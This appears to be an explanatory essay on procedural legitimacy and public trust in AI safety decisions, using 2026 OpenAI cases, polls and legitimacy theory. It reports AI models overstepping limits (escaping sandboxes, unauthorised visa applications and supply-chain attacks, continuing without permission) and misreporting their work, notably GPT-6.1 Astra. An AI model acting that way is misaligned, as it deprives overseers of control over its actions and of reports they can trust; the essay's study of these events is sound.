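# Procedural legitimacy and public trust in AI safety decisions

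## AI safety decisions and why their acceptance matters

An AI safety decision is a decision by a company or public body to release, restrict, pause, modify or withdraw an AI system based on the harm it might do. A safety mechanism is a measure that such a decision puts in place, such as a usage restriction or an outside audit. Most of these decisions concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers are mainly concerned about large cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and systems that escape human control.

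A small number of people make AI safety decisions that affect a very large number of others. Procedural legitimacy comes from how a decision is made rather than from its results. For decades, social scientists studying courts, policing and public administration have examined whether people more readily accept a decision they dislike when they think the process was fair, open and accountable. Research on AI is much newer, so anyone using the older findings has to consider how far they apply in each case.

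### The main kinds of decision

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made enough of these decisions in 2025 and 2026 to illustrate all the main kinds:

- A release threshold sets a level of capability above which a developer must add protections before going further. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records the company's judgement that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.
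- Restricted access gives a system, or its strongest functions, only to chosen users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) covers one such case.
- A training pause stops work on a model for a time. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for 11 days until 1 October 2026, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), after a model in training had got through to an outside chatbot.
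- A built-in safeguard changes what the system will do for its users. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably.
- A model withdrawal takes away a system that people already use, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, a chatbot model to which some users had grown attached.

One launch can combine several of these, as Astra's did. A company can also hold back a model that nobody outside the company has used. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

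### Who decides, and on what authority

Companies make nearly all of these decisions, under safety frameworks they write themselves. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Their shared elements include commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the protections are ready, and some form of internal and external oversight.

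OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds for each type of danger. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. For example, it could give a novice real help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI must put safeguards in place before it deploys such a model. A model at the "Critical" level introduces a threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during its development as well.

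OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including how much remaining risk to accept. The same leadership appoints the group's members and can make decisions without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. These checks are internal, and outside evaluators and experts take part largely when OpenAI asks them to.

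The company can also change the rules. In the 2025 text, OpenAI said that it would halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 3 September it released Astra with protections that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened. The company may have been learning from experience, or it may have adjusted a limit just as that limit began to constrain it. Outsiders have few ways to tell which, and that is a large part of why legitimacy is in question.

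AI safety decisions are beginning to come under law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as the company's compliance document under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. It covers smaller harms than the company's own framework does, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of losses. OpenAI still makes the first judgement on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it must document its reasons, report certain incidents and review the framework at least once a year.

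The United States federal government relied on voluntary commitments, including a White House accord of September 2026, before taking a harder line in October. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form. The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded that companies must report such incidents and repair the damage, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement left enforcement and penalties unclear. It is hard to say yet whether the requirement is a legal duty or strong political pressure.

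### Legitimacy, trust and acceptance

A decision-maker has normative legitimacy if it is entitled to decide under stated moral or legal standards, and perceived legitimacy if the people affected believe it is entitled to decide. Philosophers and lawyers can argue about normative legitimacy without asking anyone's opinion, but researchers have to measure perceived legitimacy by finding out what people think.

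In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) works with perceived rather than normative legitimacy. He cites a 2021 study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that respondents in China saw policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate when the policies took proper legal form, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. A government can evidently gain perceived legitimacy for a policy that fails most liberal standards of normative legitimacy. Procedural legitimacy can be of either kind, because a process may meet a standard of fairness or only appear to.

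Trust is reliance on a decision-maker. Performance-based trust rests on competence and a record of good results, while procedural trust rests on a belief that the decision-maker acts fairly, openly and accountably. Decision acceptance is narrower than trust. It is a person's willingness to go along with a particular decision, including one they opposed.

Trust, perceived legitimacy and acceptance usually occur together, which makes them easy to confuse. A security engineer at a hospital after the Astra launch may well trust OpenAI's measurements. A commentary from the Dukakis Institute, a think tank, credits the company with unusually good disclosure, including of facts against its own interest, but objects that OpenAI set the "Critical" threshold, devised the scale and does the assessing. The engineer might share that objection and deny that a private firm has any right to decide which hospitals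 get the best defensive tools. She might still accept the restriction because she thinks the danger is real and would rather have a questionable gatekeeper than none. She would then trust the company and accept its decision while regarding its authority as illegitimate. If she followed the restriction only because she had no way around it, she would be complying without accepting it.

Abiri's central argument is that good performance does not produce legitimacy by itself. His main evidence is social media. The platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet the public still came to ask why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. Some firms responded by adopting court-like procedures. The best-known example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions and publishes reasoned opinions. Abiri thinks such procedures can justify how a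 company uses its power but cannot explain why it should have that power. If he is right, a private developer can gain only limited legitimacy from better procedures.

One objection is that companies routinely make decisions about their own products, and nobody expects a car maker to seek public authorisation before it delays a model. The strength of this objection depends largely on whether an AI safety decision is more like a product decision or an act of government, which probably varies from case to case. A pause in training looks like an ordinary business decision. Choosing which organisations may use the strongest tool for finding software flaws, while attackers are looking for the same flaws, looks more like allocating a public good. Abiri's essay is also a conceptual argument built on other people's research, and it contains no measurements of how the public sees any particular AI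 safety decision.

### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists sort the sources of legitimacy using a scheme developed largely for the European Union. Fritz Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999) distinguished input legitimacy from output legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from the participation of the governed in decisions, above all through elections. Output legitimacy comes from solving problems effectively and in the general interest. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added throughput legitimacy, which concerns how institutions turn demands into decisions. Schmidt judges it by efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation.

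Transparency and accountability therefore belong to throughput. Inclusion belongs to both input (who gets a say) and throughput (how a decision-maker treats the views it has gathered). Procedural legitimacy roughly covers throughput and this participatory side of input, but not output.

Schmidt also argued that more output can make up for less input. For example, people put up with an unelected central bank if it keeps prices stable. Good throughput, meaning a well-run process, cannot make up for bad results or for the public having no say, but a corrupt or secretive process can undermine both output and input. Scharpf and Schmidt meant their categories mainly as standards for judging institutions. Whether the public weighs them in the same way is an empirical question.

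Under this scheme, a company such as OpenAI has almost no input legitimacy, because the public elects none of its decision-makers and has no vote on the thresholds. The company has put its effort into throughput, with published criteria, an advisory group, a board committee and public test results. Output is hard to judge, because a safety decision often succeeds by preventing a disaster, which leaves no visible result.

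*AI backlash is brewing* (Institute for Human Rights and Business [IHRB], 2026) argues that communities near new data centres are consulted without feeling heard, and that restricted release of frontier models concentrates power in a few firms. Both complaints concern who takes part and who holds control. The British think tank IPPR (2026) focuses on results instead, warning the UK government of a backlash unless people can see that they benefit from AI. The two organisations would prescribe different remedies for public discontent, and better procedure would satisfy only IHRB.

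### What acceptance changes in practice

Some safety mechanisms need little cooperation from the public. A training pause, for example, lasts as long as the company's managers maintain it. Restrictions on use need more cooperation because they affect users every day, and some users will try to get around them. OpenAI's framework lists countermeasures including automatic monitoring, human investigation, identity checks, bans, and further checks to stop banned users from opening new accounts. Each becomes more expensive as more people try to get around it. Criminals will try whatever they think of the company's procedures. Acceptance matters more for the much larger group of ordinary users who, after a refusal they find unreasonable, decide whether to drop the request, look for a workaround or take it elsewhere.

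Abiri draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people obey authorities partly because they see them as legitimate, not only because they benefit from obeying. Tyler mainly studied the police and the courts, and his finding applies imperfectly to AI companies because chatbot users, unlike citizens dealing with the police, can switch to a rival. Weak legitimacy may therefore lead users to leave more than to disobey, which matters for safety if the rival has fewer safeguards. OpenAI's framework allows for the resulting competitive pressure. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the other developer.

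Acceptance also affects how long a decision lasts. Companies can rewrite their frameworks and governments can change course within weeks, as Washington did in October 2026. Abiri notes that social media platforms that lost public recognition risked losing users and facing tighter regulation. Such pressure can lead to dropping a safeguard that users resent or imposing one that a company resisted.

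Safety decisions also impose burdens, often on people who had no part in making them. According to Axios, OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI also says its newer safety requirements slow its releases. People have to be willing to accept such burdens to prevent harms that most of them will never see.

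Public acceptance does not show that a decision is safe. The public may accept a reckless release because it likes the product. A company may also win acceptance through what Abiri calls "legitimacy-washing", using procedures that do not constrain it, such as published rules that do not affect its decisions or consultations whose responses it ignores.

### How experiments isolate the effect of procedure

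Real decisions differ in too many ways to show how procedure affects acceptance, so researchers often ask people to react to invented ones. In a vignette experiment, participants read a short description of a decision and rate it, while the researcher varies some details at random. Half might read that a company restricted a model after an outside audit, and the other half that it acted on its own judgement. Because chance determines who reads which version, a clear difference in average acceptance between the groups suggests that the audit affected acceptance, rather than differences between the participants.

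A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. Participants see two decisions side by side, each with a random combination of features such as who decided, whether the public had a say, whether the decision-maker gave reasons and how strict the restriction is. They choose one, then repeat this with more pairs. For each feature, the researcher calculates how much more often people choose the decisions that have it, averaged over the other features. In an invented example, if people chose 56 percent of the decisions that included an audit and 44 percent of those without one, the audit's effect would be 12 percentage points. The researcher measures the effect of strictness on the same scale, and can therefore compare the weight of procedure with that of outcome favourability, meaning how closely the decision matches what a person wanted.

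A weakness of both designs is that someone who calls a fictional restriction acceptable gives up nothing, and may react differently when a real system refuses a real request.

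## How legitimacy is assessed

An investigator can assess the normative legitimacy of a safety decision by checking the decision against stated standards, and its perceived legitimacy by asking the people affected or watching what they do. A decision that meets every standard may still anger the public.

OpenAI's September 2026 decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a useful case for trying out both methods, but a difficult one because many people would have liked the result whatever they thought of the process.

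### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI dropped its plan to bring GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. It did so because the model had failed to meet the company's safety and alignment standards in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Alignment is the degree to which a system acts as the people in charge of it intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the tasks it had permission to do and for telling the user what it had done.

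Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in testing, the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, relied on external tools when that was unsafe, and misreported its own actions. Jain also said that OpenAI had made progress against "model laziness", the tendency of a model to put in less effort when a task gets hard, but had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The model that had reached an outside chatbot during training on 20 September was not Astra.

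Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, but the Journal did not name the evaluations. In their headlines, Mint described OpenAI's decision about the model's release as a pause, while Moon (2026) described it as a cancellation in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI next released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

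### Beetham's three tests

The British political theorist David Beetham set out the best-known tests in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991). Power is legitimate, on his account, to the extent that:

- it conforms to established rules;
- people can justify those rules by beliefs that the powerful and their subjects share;
- the subjects express consent through their actions.

Beetham objected to treating legitimacy as simply the belief that power is legitimate, a habit he traced to the sociologist Max Weber. He thought investigators should ask whether a power can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, rather than whether people believe in it. His tests therefore don't fit entirely within the normative approach. An outsider can apply them as stated standards without polling anyone about the decision, but the second test depends on what a particular society believes. Abiri uses the same three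 tests for perceived legitimacy, which is closer to the position Beetham criticised.

Conformity to the law is easy to assess, because companies are generally free not to sell a product and nothing in the public accounts suggests that OpenAI had a duty to release this one. Conformity to OpenAI's own rules is harder to check. Its Preparedness Framework sets thresholds by capability, and OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra under it for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. A model that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work need not be more dangerous in any of these categories, so Jain's "bar" seems to come from somewhere else. It may come from the alignment thresholds that OpenAI says it strengthened during the summer, after its agents had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face. Press accounts of the decision do not specify the bar's level or identify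 a document that contains it.

OpenAI has also changed what the framework covers. When it revised the framework in April 2025, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that "downgrading deception" looked like a mistake. Another safety researcher, speaking anonymously, thought it reasonable to address disinformation and malicious persuasion through the terms of service, partly because such risks are hard to evaluate before release. Both were discussing people who use a model to manipulate others, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra misinformed its own users. The dispute is still relevant because a company can follow its published rules exactly while those rules omit a danger that others consider serious.

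Rules should also apply consistently to similar cases. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card for those models, the report on testing and safeguards that a developer publishes with a release. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Poor reporting had been half of the stated case against GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, seven weeks earlier. The problem may well have been milder in the newer models, or OpenAI may have weighed it against improvements elsewhere. Outsiders would need GPT-6.1 Astra's scores to tell whether its successor met the same standard or a lower one.

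In Beetham's scheme, power is justifiable if it comes from a rightful source and serves a proper purpose. The purpose is easier to justify here, because few people would defend selling an assistant that gives a false account of what it has done, and American opinion in the autumn of 2026 strongly favoured caution. The source of the power can also be justified by the common belief that a product's owner may decline to sell it.

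That justification, however, supports OpenAI's power to withhold a model much better than its power to release one, because a release can endanger people who never agreed to anything. Withholding can do harm too, but in this case customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. Someone could therefore accept that OpenAI had the right to make the September decision but deny that it had the right to launch in November. An outsider can argue this from public evidence, although no document will settle it.

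For Beetham, consent means acts such as voting, swearing allegiance or signing a contract, not private opinions. Paying for ChatGPT is roughly that kind of act, but subscribers agree only to the terms of a service, and nobody could subscribe to GPT-6.1 Astra. People who do not use OpenAI's products have performed no relevant act. There is no mention of consultation in the press accounts. On the public evidence, the decision does not pass the consent test, but how much that matters depends on whether a company needs anyone's consent to withhold something.

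### The tests of administrative law

Administrative law, which governs public agencies, offers more practical tests. Abiri takes these from the legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule, who say an agency should give reasons, let people participate, and submit to review. In the United States, an agency that wants to make a rule normally publishes a draft, invites comments, and explains its final choice, and a court can strike the rule down if the record shows it to be arbitrary. None of this binds a private company's launch decisions, so the tests apply to OpenAI only by analogy.

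OpenAI promptly gave reasons, which described the kinds of failure it found. It left out the names of the two evaluations, the scores and the pass mark, so readers can understand the decision but cannot check it. OpenAI published far more about GPT-6 Astra, which it did release. Its system card reports a new suite of alignment evaluations and a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In the simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

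Disclosing less about shelved models than released ones makes commercial sense, because a shelved model has no users who need to know its faults. But anyone trying to judge how OpenAI makes decisions would learn more from a model that narrowly missed the threshold for release than from one that passed easily.

As far as the published accounts show, no member of the public took part in the decision. It is hard to see how anyone could have, since the evidence was new test results on an unreleased system. Agencies with the same problem usually open their general rules to public comment and decide individual cases on the record. By analogy, the public would take part in setting the standard for release, and the company or a regulator would apply it. Abiri would reserve full public rule-making for systems that meaningfully affect speech, access to opportunities or legal outcomes, and impose lighter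 duties on others. A model meant for ChatGPT would probably qualify for full rule-making, but OpenAI describes the release standard as its own.

Review is a way to challenge a decision before someone impartial, within a set time, with a remedy if the challenge succeeds. Abiri calls this "a credible second look". OpenAI's board can reverse management's decisions, but a developer who had planned a product around the October launch has no comparable way to challenge them, and neither does someone who thinks the company should have shelved GPT-6 Astra as well.

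Outside testing is a weaker form of review but still worth having, as the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, shows. OpenAI's system card describes it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found it more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation. Such attacks reach victims through software or suppliers they rely on. Both findings may be correct, because the two organisations tested different things, but a reader who had only OpenAI's account would have had a more favourable view of the model. The accounts of the GPT-6.1 Astra decision mention no outside test.

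Public documents support fairly firm conclusions about legal conformity, consent and participation, and partial ones about reasons and review. They do not show whether OpenAI followed its own rules, even though a company's safety framework should make that the easiest question to answer.

### Survey measures

Surveys can measure perceived legitimacy, and most of the standard questions come from research on courts and the police. In 2010 and 2011, the European Social Survey, which covers more than two dozen countries, asked a set of questions that drew on Beetham's tests. It asked people how often the police made fair and impartial decisions, and how often they explained their decisions when asked. To measure the shared beliefs that Beetham describes, it asked whether the police had the same sense of right and wrong as the respondent. It also asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, how far it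 was their duty to back police decisions even when they disagreed with them.

Other researchers ask about a single decision, as Esaiasson and colleagues do in their experiments on acceptance. Political scientists who study the US Supreme Court measure whether people accept its right to decide by asking them whether it should lose the power to rule on certain kinds of controversial issues.

Adapted to GPT-6.1 Astra, the items might read as follows, each with a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree":

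- Fairness of the process: "OpenAI made this decision in a fair way."
- Willingness to accept: "I accept this decision, even if I would have decided differently."
- Willingness to comply: "If OpenAI limited what I could do with a model, I would keep to the limits."
- Right to decide: "OpenAI has the right to decide whether to release a model like this one."

The survey item on fairness partly measures whether respondents liked the outcome, because people tend to call a process fair when it gave them what they wanted. Many respondents will also know nothing about the process and answer from their general opinion of the company.

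The acceptance item is informative mainly for people who opposed the decision. People who were glad the model was shelved did not have to accept an outcome they disliked, and people who had never heard of it may tick "agree" out of indifference. A survey on GPT-6.1 Astra would need to identify people who had wanted the model, such as programmers waiting for a better Codex, and analyse their answers separately. The compliance item relies on people's predictions of their own behaviour, and they tend to overestimate how much they will comply.

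The question about the right to decide comes closest to measuring perceived legitimacy, but the answer may depend on the decision. A respondent might agree that OpenAI has the right to withhold a model but not that it has the right to release one, and a question about "decisions on AI models" would not distinguish these views.

### Behavioural measures

Researchers can also study behavior, most directly by measuring compliance. For a usage restriction, a company could count how many users try to get around it, how many return under a new account after a ban, and how both numbers change when it explains the rule differently. But people also comply because they fear being caught or have no alternative, so a high compliance rate is weak evidence that they consider the rule legitimate.

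Protest clearly signals objection, but only from the few who feel strongly enough to act. The photograph with Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group holding signs for AI restrictions outside New York's City Hall. Counting them would badly understate a concern that most Americans express in polls. Protest also takes organisation, and a public that doesn't protest may be content, unaware or resigned.

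Exit means leaving, for example by cancelling a subscription or moving to another provider. Companies know how many customers leave, but people also leave over price or because a rival's model is better. Employees can leave too. A researcher at Anthropic publicly quit in September 2026 over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, according to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He was protesting the direction of the field more than any one safety decision.

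Most of these measures yield no useful evidence when a model is shelved. Users have no rule to obey or break, and customers who left OpenAI in October 2026 could have had many reasons. Behavioural evidence is much more useful for restrictions on systems that people already use.

### How perceived legitimacy can be manufactured

People judge a process mostly by its visible features, which an organisation can supply without the substance. In Fu, Xu and Zhang's study of Chinese respondents, which Abiri cites, signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to speak, respect and neutrality, raised perceived legitimacy even more than proper legal form did. This is encouraging for supporters of fair procedures, but officials can stage those signs too, for example by holding a hearing when the outcome is already fixed.

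Abiri also draws on organisational sociology. Meyer and Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures partly as ceremony, to reassure the audiences they depend on. Edelman found that companies can win deference by displaying policies, training programmes and review boards that change little in practice. A survey will not detect this, because respondents know that a review board exists but not whether it has ever overruled anyone. A competitor or political campaign can also manipulate opinion in the other direction, by persuading people that a sound process was rigged.

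The natural check is to apply the normative tests, asking whether a review body has reversed a decision or whether a rule has ever made the company give something up. By that standard, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of good faith than any published framework, since OpenAI gave up a planned launch and let the news come out on the eve of its annual developer conference. The evidence is not conclusive, because a successor was on sale seven weeks later and OpenAI may have given up fairly little.

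Manufactured legitimacy is also fragile. Abiri argues that legal forms raise perceived legitimacy only while people believe they are a sincere sign that power is bound by rules, and lower it once people think they are just for show. A high survey score may therefore be accurate when the survey is taken but a poor guide to how the public will react when it learns more.

### What the polls of autumn 2026 measured

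Several American pollsters asked about AI in the weeks around the GPT-6.1 Astra decision. A poll can measure at least three separate things, so commentators can easily misread the results as a verdict on the legitimacy of AI companies' choices. Support for a policy is a view about what should happen. Trust in an actor is a view of a person or organisation in general. The legitimacy of a particular decision is a view about whether the decision-maker was entitled to make that choice in that way.

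The pollsters used different methods:

- Reuters/Ipsos questioned 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points.
- AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of 2.9 points, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. It drew them from a probability-based panel, meaning one whose members the organisers select at random instead of letting people volunteer.
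- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a national poll of adults released on 30 September. For its previous AI poll, in March, Quinnipiac had telephoned 1,397 randomly selected adults, with a margin of 3.3 points, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also reports a national poll.

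| Poll | What it asked about | Result | What the answer measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% none | Trust in an actor |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose | Support for a policy |
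| Quinnipiac University Poll | What US AI companies should do about the pace of development (four options) | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down | Support for a policy |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worry that they have not | Trust in an actor, based on performance |
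| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad | Support for a policy |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Whether safe and responsible development or staying ahead of other countries matters more | 73% safety, 23% staying ahead | Support for a policy |
| AP-NORC, in Labow and Fortune | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | General attitude to AI, close to support for a policy |
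| AP-NORC, in Labow | Which party would handle AI better | 23% Democrats, 21% Republicans, 39% neither | Trust in an actor |
| CBS News | Slowing or stopping AI development | Americans want to slow it, not stop it | Support for a policy |

None of these questions measured the legitimacy of a particular decision. Most of the polls were also too early to cover GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News and Reuters/Ipsos had finished before OpenAI's announcement, and AP-NORC's interviews ended the same day. Quinnipiac published its poll two days later, but its questions on leaders, standards and pace don't mention a specific decision.

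It would be a mistake to infer the missing measurement from the other two. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 77 percent wanted those companies to stop or slow down, so at least 51 percent held both views. When these people heard that OpenAI had shelved a model, they could welcome the decision while still distrusting the company. Their answers would have looked favorable to OpenAI in a poll about approval alone and unfavorable in a poll about trust alone.

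The 86 percent support for safety standards also needs careful interpretation, because Quinnipiac asked about independent standards. Respondents who said yes were not endorsing standards that OpenAI sets for itself, and may have been rejecting them. Quinnipiac did mention slower development as a drawback, which makes the result more robust than support for safety in the abstract. But most people would hardly notice slower development, and some already wanted it.

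Wording also explains some of the apparent disagreement. Support for slowing down was 55 percent in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, while Quinnipiac's two options for restraint drew a combined 77 percent. Nearly a third of the Reuters/Ipsos sample was unsure or gave no answer, and Quinnipiac offered four courses of action. Quinnipiac's option to "stop" applied only until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, so it may have attracted people who would reject a permanent ban. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the CBS News finding that Americans do not want to stop AI.

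Public opinion on the pace of AI seems to have been stable. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63 percent held that view in February, almost the same share as AP-NORC found in September, despite a summer of security incidents. The comparison is rough because 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, and AP-NORC's published results leave almost no room for that answer.

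A few pollsters have come closer to measuring who people think has the right to decide by asking who should oversee AI. In an earlier Fox News poll, voters split between the technology industry (28 percent), state governments (26 percent) and Congress (24 percent), with 11 percent for the president. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 21 October, found that Americans most trusted independent experts from outside both government and industry to regulate AI. Only about a tenth of voters in the Fox News poll could have chosen anyone of that kind, so the industry's narrow lead may reflect the options offered. Both questions are also about regulating AI in general, and a person who wants outside experts to write the rules might still think OpenAI entitled to cancel its own launch.

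People can also want a rule without trusting those who would make it. Most respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. But in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, a poll from earlier in the year, 63 percent of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. If the government took over release decisions from companies, it would have public support for the move but would also have its own legitimacy problem.

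Polls taken after the decision have found similar views. Navigator Research put support for more regulation at 66 percent, up six points since December 2025, with majorities among Democrats, independents and Republicans. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) describes a survey that found distrust of big technology companies in both parties. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports that in November, 33 percent of US adults had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's best interests, the lowest share for any group in the question. That is higher than the 24 percent who told Quinnipiac they had at least some trust in AI company leaders, but Pew asked about a broader group and a more specific kind of confidence. The question in YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the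 leaders* (2026) is about trustworthiness "in general", so it measures overall trust rather than trust in a particular decision.

All of these samples are American, although OpenAI's decisions affect users in most of the world. The nearest international comparison is an older survey about governments, which Pew conducted in 25 countries and published in October 2025. A median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. If that pattern still holds, an American safety decision may look less legitimate abroad than at home, even when the procedure is the same.

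## Trust based on performance and trust based on procedure

Nearly three in four Americans polled in September 2026 had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but their reasons may have differed. Some people doubt that the companies can control what they build. Others think the companies are highly capable but suspect them of putting profit before public safety. A run of good test results might reassure people who doubt the companies' skill, but would do little to reassure those who doubt their honesty.

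### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Much of the research on this difference goes back to *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995). Its authors, the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control it. They named three qualities that make a person or organisation seem trustworthy:

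- Ability is skill in a particular area. A patient may trust a surgeon with an operation and not with a tax return.
- Benevolence is goodwill towards the person who trusts, beyond any hope of profit.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable.

People may not separate all three when they judge organisations they barely know. *Origins and consequences of public trust* (Terwel, 2009) describes Metlay's test of seven possible ingredients of trust in an institution, including openness, honesty, fairness, concern and competence. Respondents' answers fell into two clusters, with competence alone in one and the other six ingredients in the second.

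Performance-based trust corresponds to ability. Procedural trust is closest to integrity, because the way an organisation makes decisions is one of the few signs outsiders have of its principles. The match is loose, since a company could have admirable principles and still make decisions in secret. Most experiments on trust vary an organisation's honesty or values rather than its decision procedure, so they provide only indirect evidence about procedural trust.

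### The trust, confidence and cooperation model

Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher, who study how the public responds to hazards, built the two-part division into a model of why people cooperate with those who manage or report on risks. They tested it on the risks of electromagnetic fields in *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model* (2003). Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, set out a simplified version, which runs as follows:

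1. A person learns something about an organisation's values, often from what it says about its aims, and judges how similar they are to their own. Similar values produce trust in its motives, which the model simply calls "trust".
2. Separately, the person looks at how well the organisation has performed in the past. A good record produces trust in its competence, which the model calls "confidence".
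3. Trust and confidence each make the person more willing to cooperate.
4. Willingness turns into behaviour, such as following the organisation's advice.

The two paths are linked in one way. Trust in an organisation's motives can affect how a person interprets its record, making poor performance look less damning. Siegrist and colleagues included this link because research on first impressions had found that information about morality tends to outweigh information about performance.

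The model implies that a failure affects the two kinds of trust differently. Suppose a developer promises to keep a dangerous AI system inside a closed test environment, and the system gets out. Confidence falls because the company's record is now worse. People who trust the company's motives may blame the escape on bad luck or a hard technical problem, and that trust need not change. It will change if they learn that managers knew the environment was weak and went ahead to save time, because that is information about the company's values. They then also lose their reason for judging its record generously.

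Most tests of the model had relied on questionnaires, so Twyman and colleagues ran an experiment with 152 students in London. The students estimated the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving, mining and riding a motorbike, with advice from a government agency and a consumer organisation. One adviser's figures typically missed the true value by around 5 percent and the other's by around 20 percent. For the first 16 activities, the students saw the true figure after each estimate and could learn which adviser was more accurate. For the last 16, they had only the advice. The students also saw that one adviser agreed with them on five general statements, about matters such as money and the environment, and that the other disagreed on all five.

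Accuracy and shared values both increased trust. On a scale where 0.5 meant equal trust in the two advisers and 0.66 meant twice as much trust in the better one, the students' use of the advice scored 0.61 when the agency was more accurate and 0.58 when the consumer organisation was. Their stated trust scored only 0.57 and 0.55. The students relied on the better adviser more than they said they did, which is a reason for caution about surveys of trust. The effects of accuracy and values were independent. Students judged a poor adviser no less harshly when it shared their values, so the experiment supported the two paths but not the link between them.

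### Competence and integrity in carbon capture

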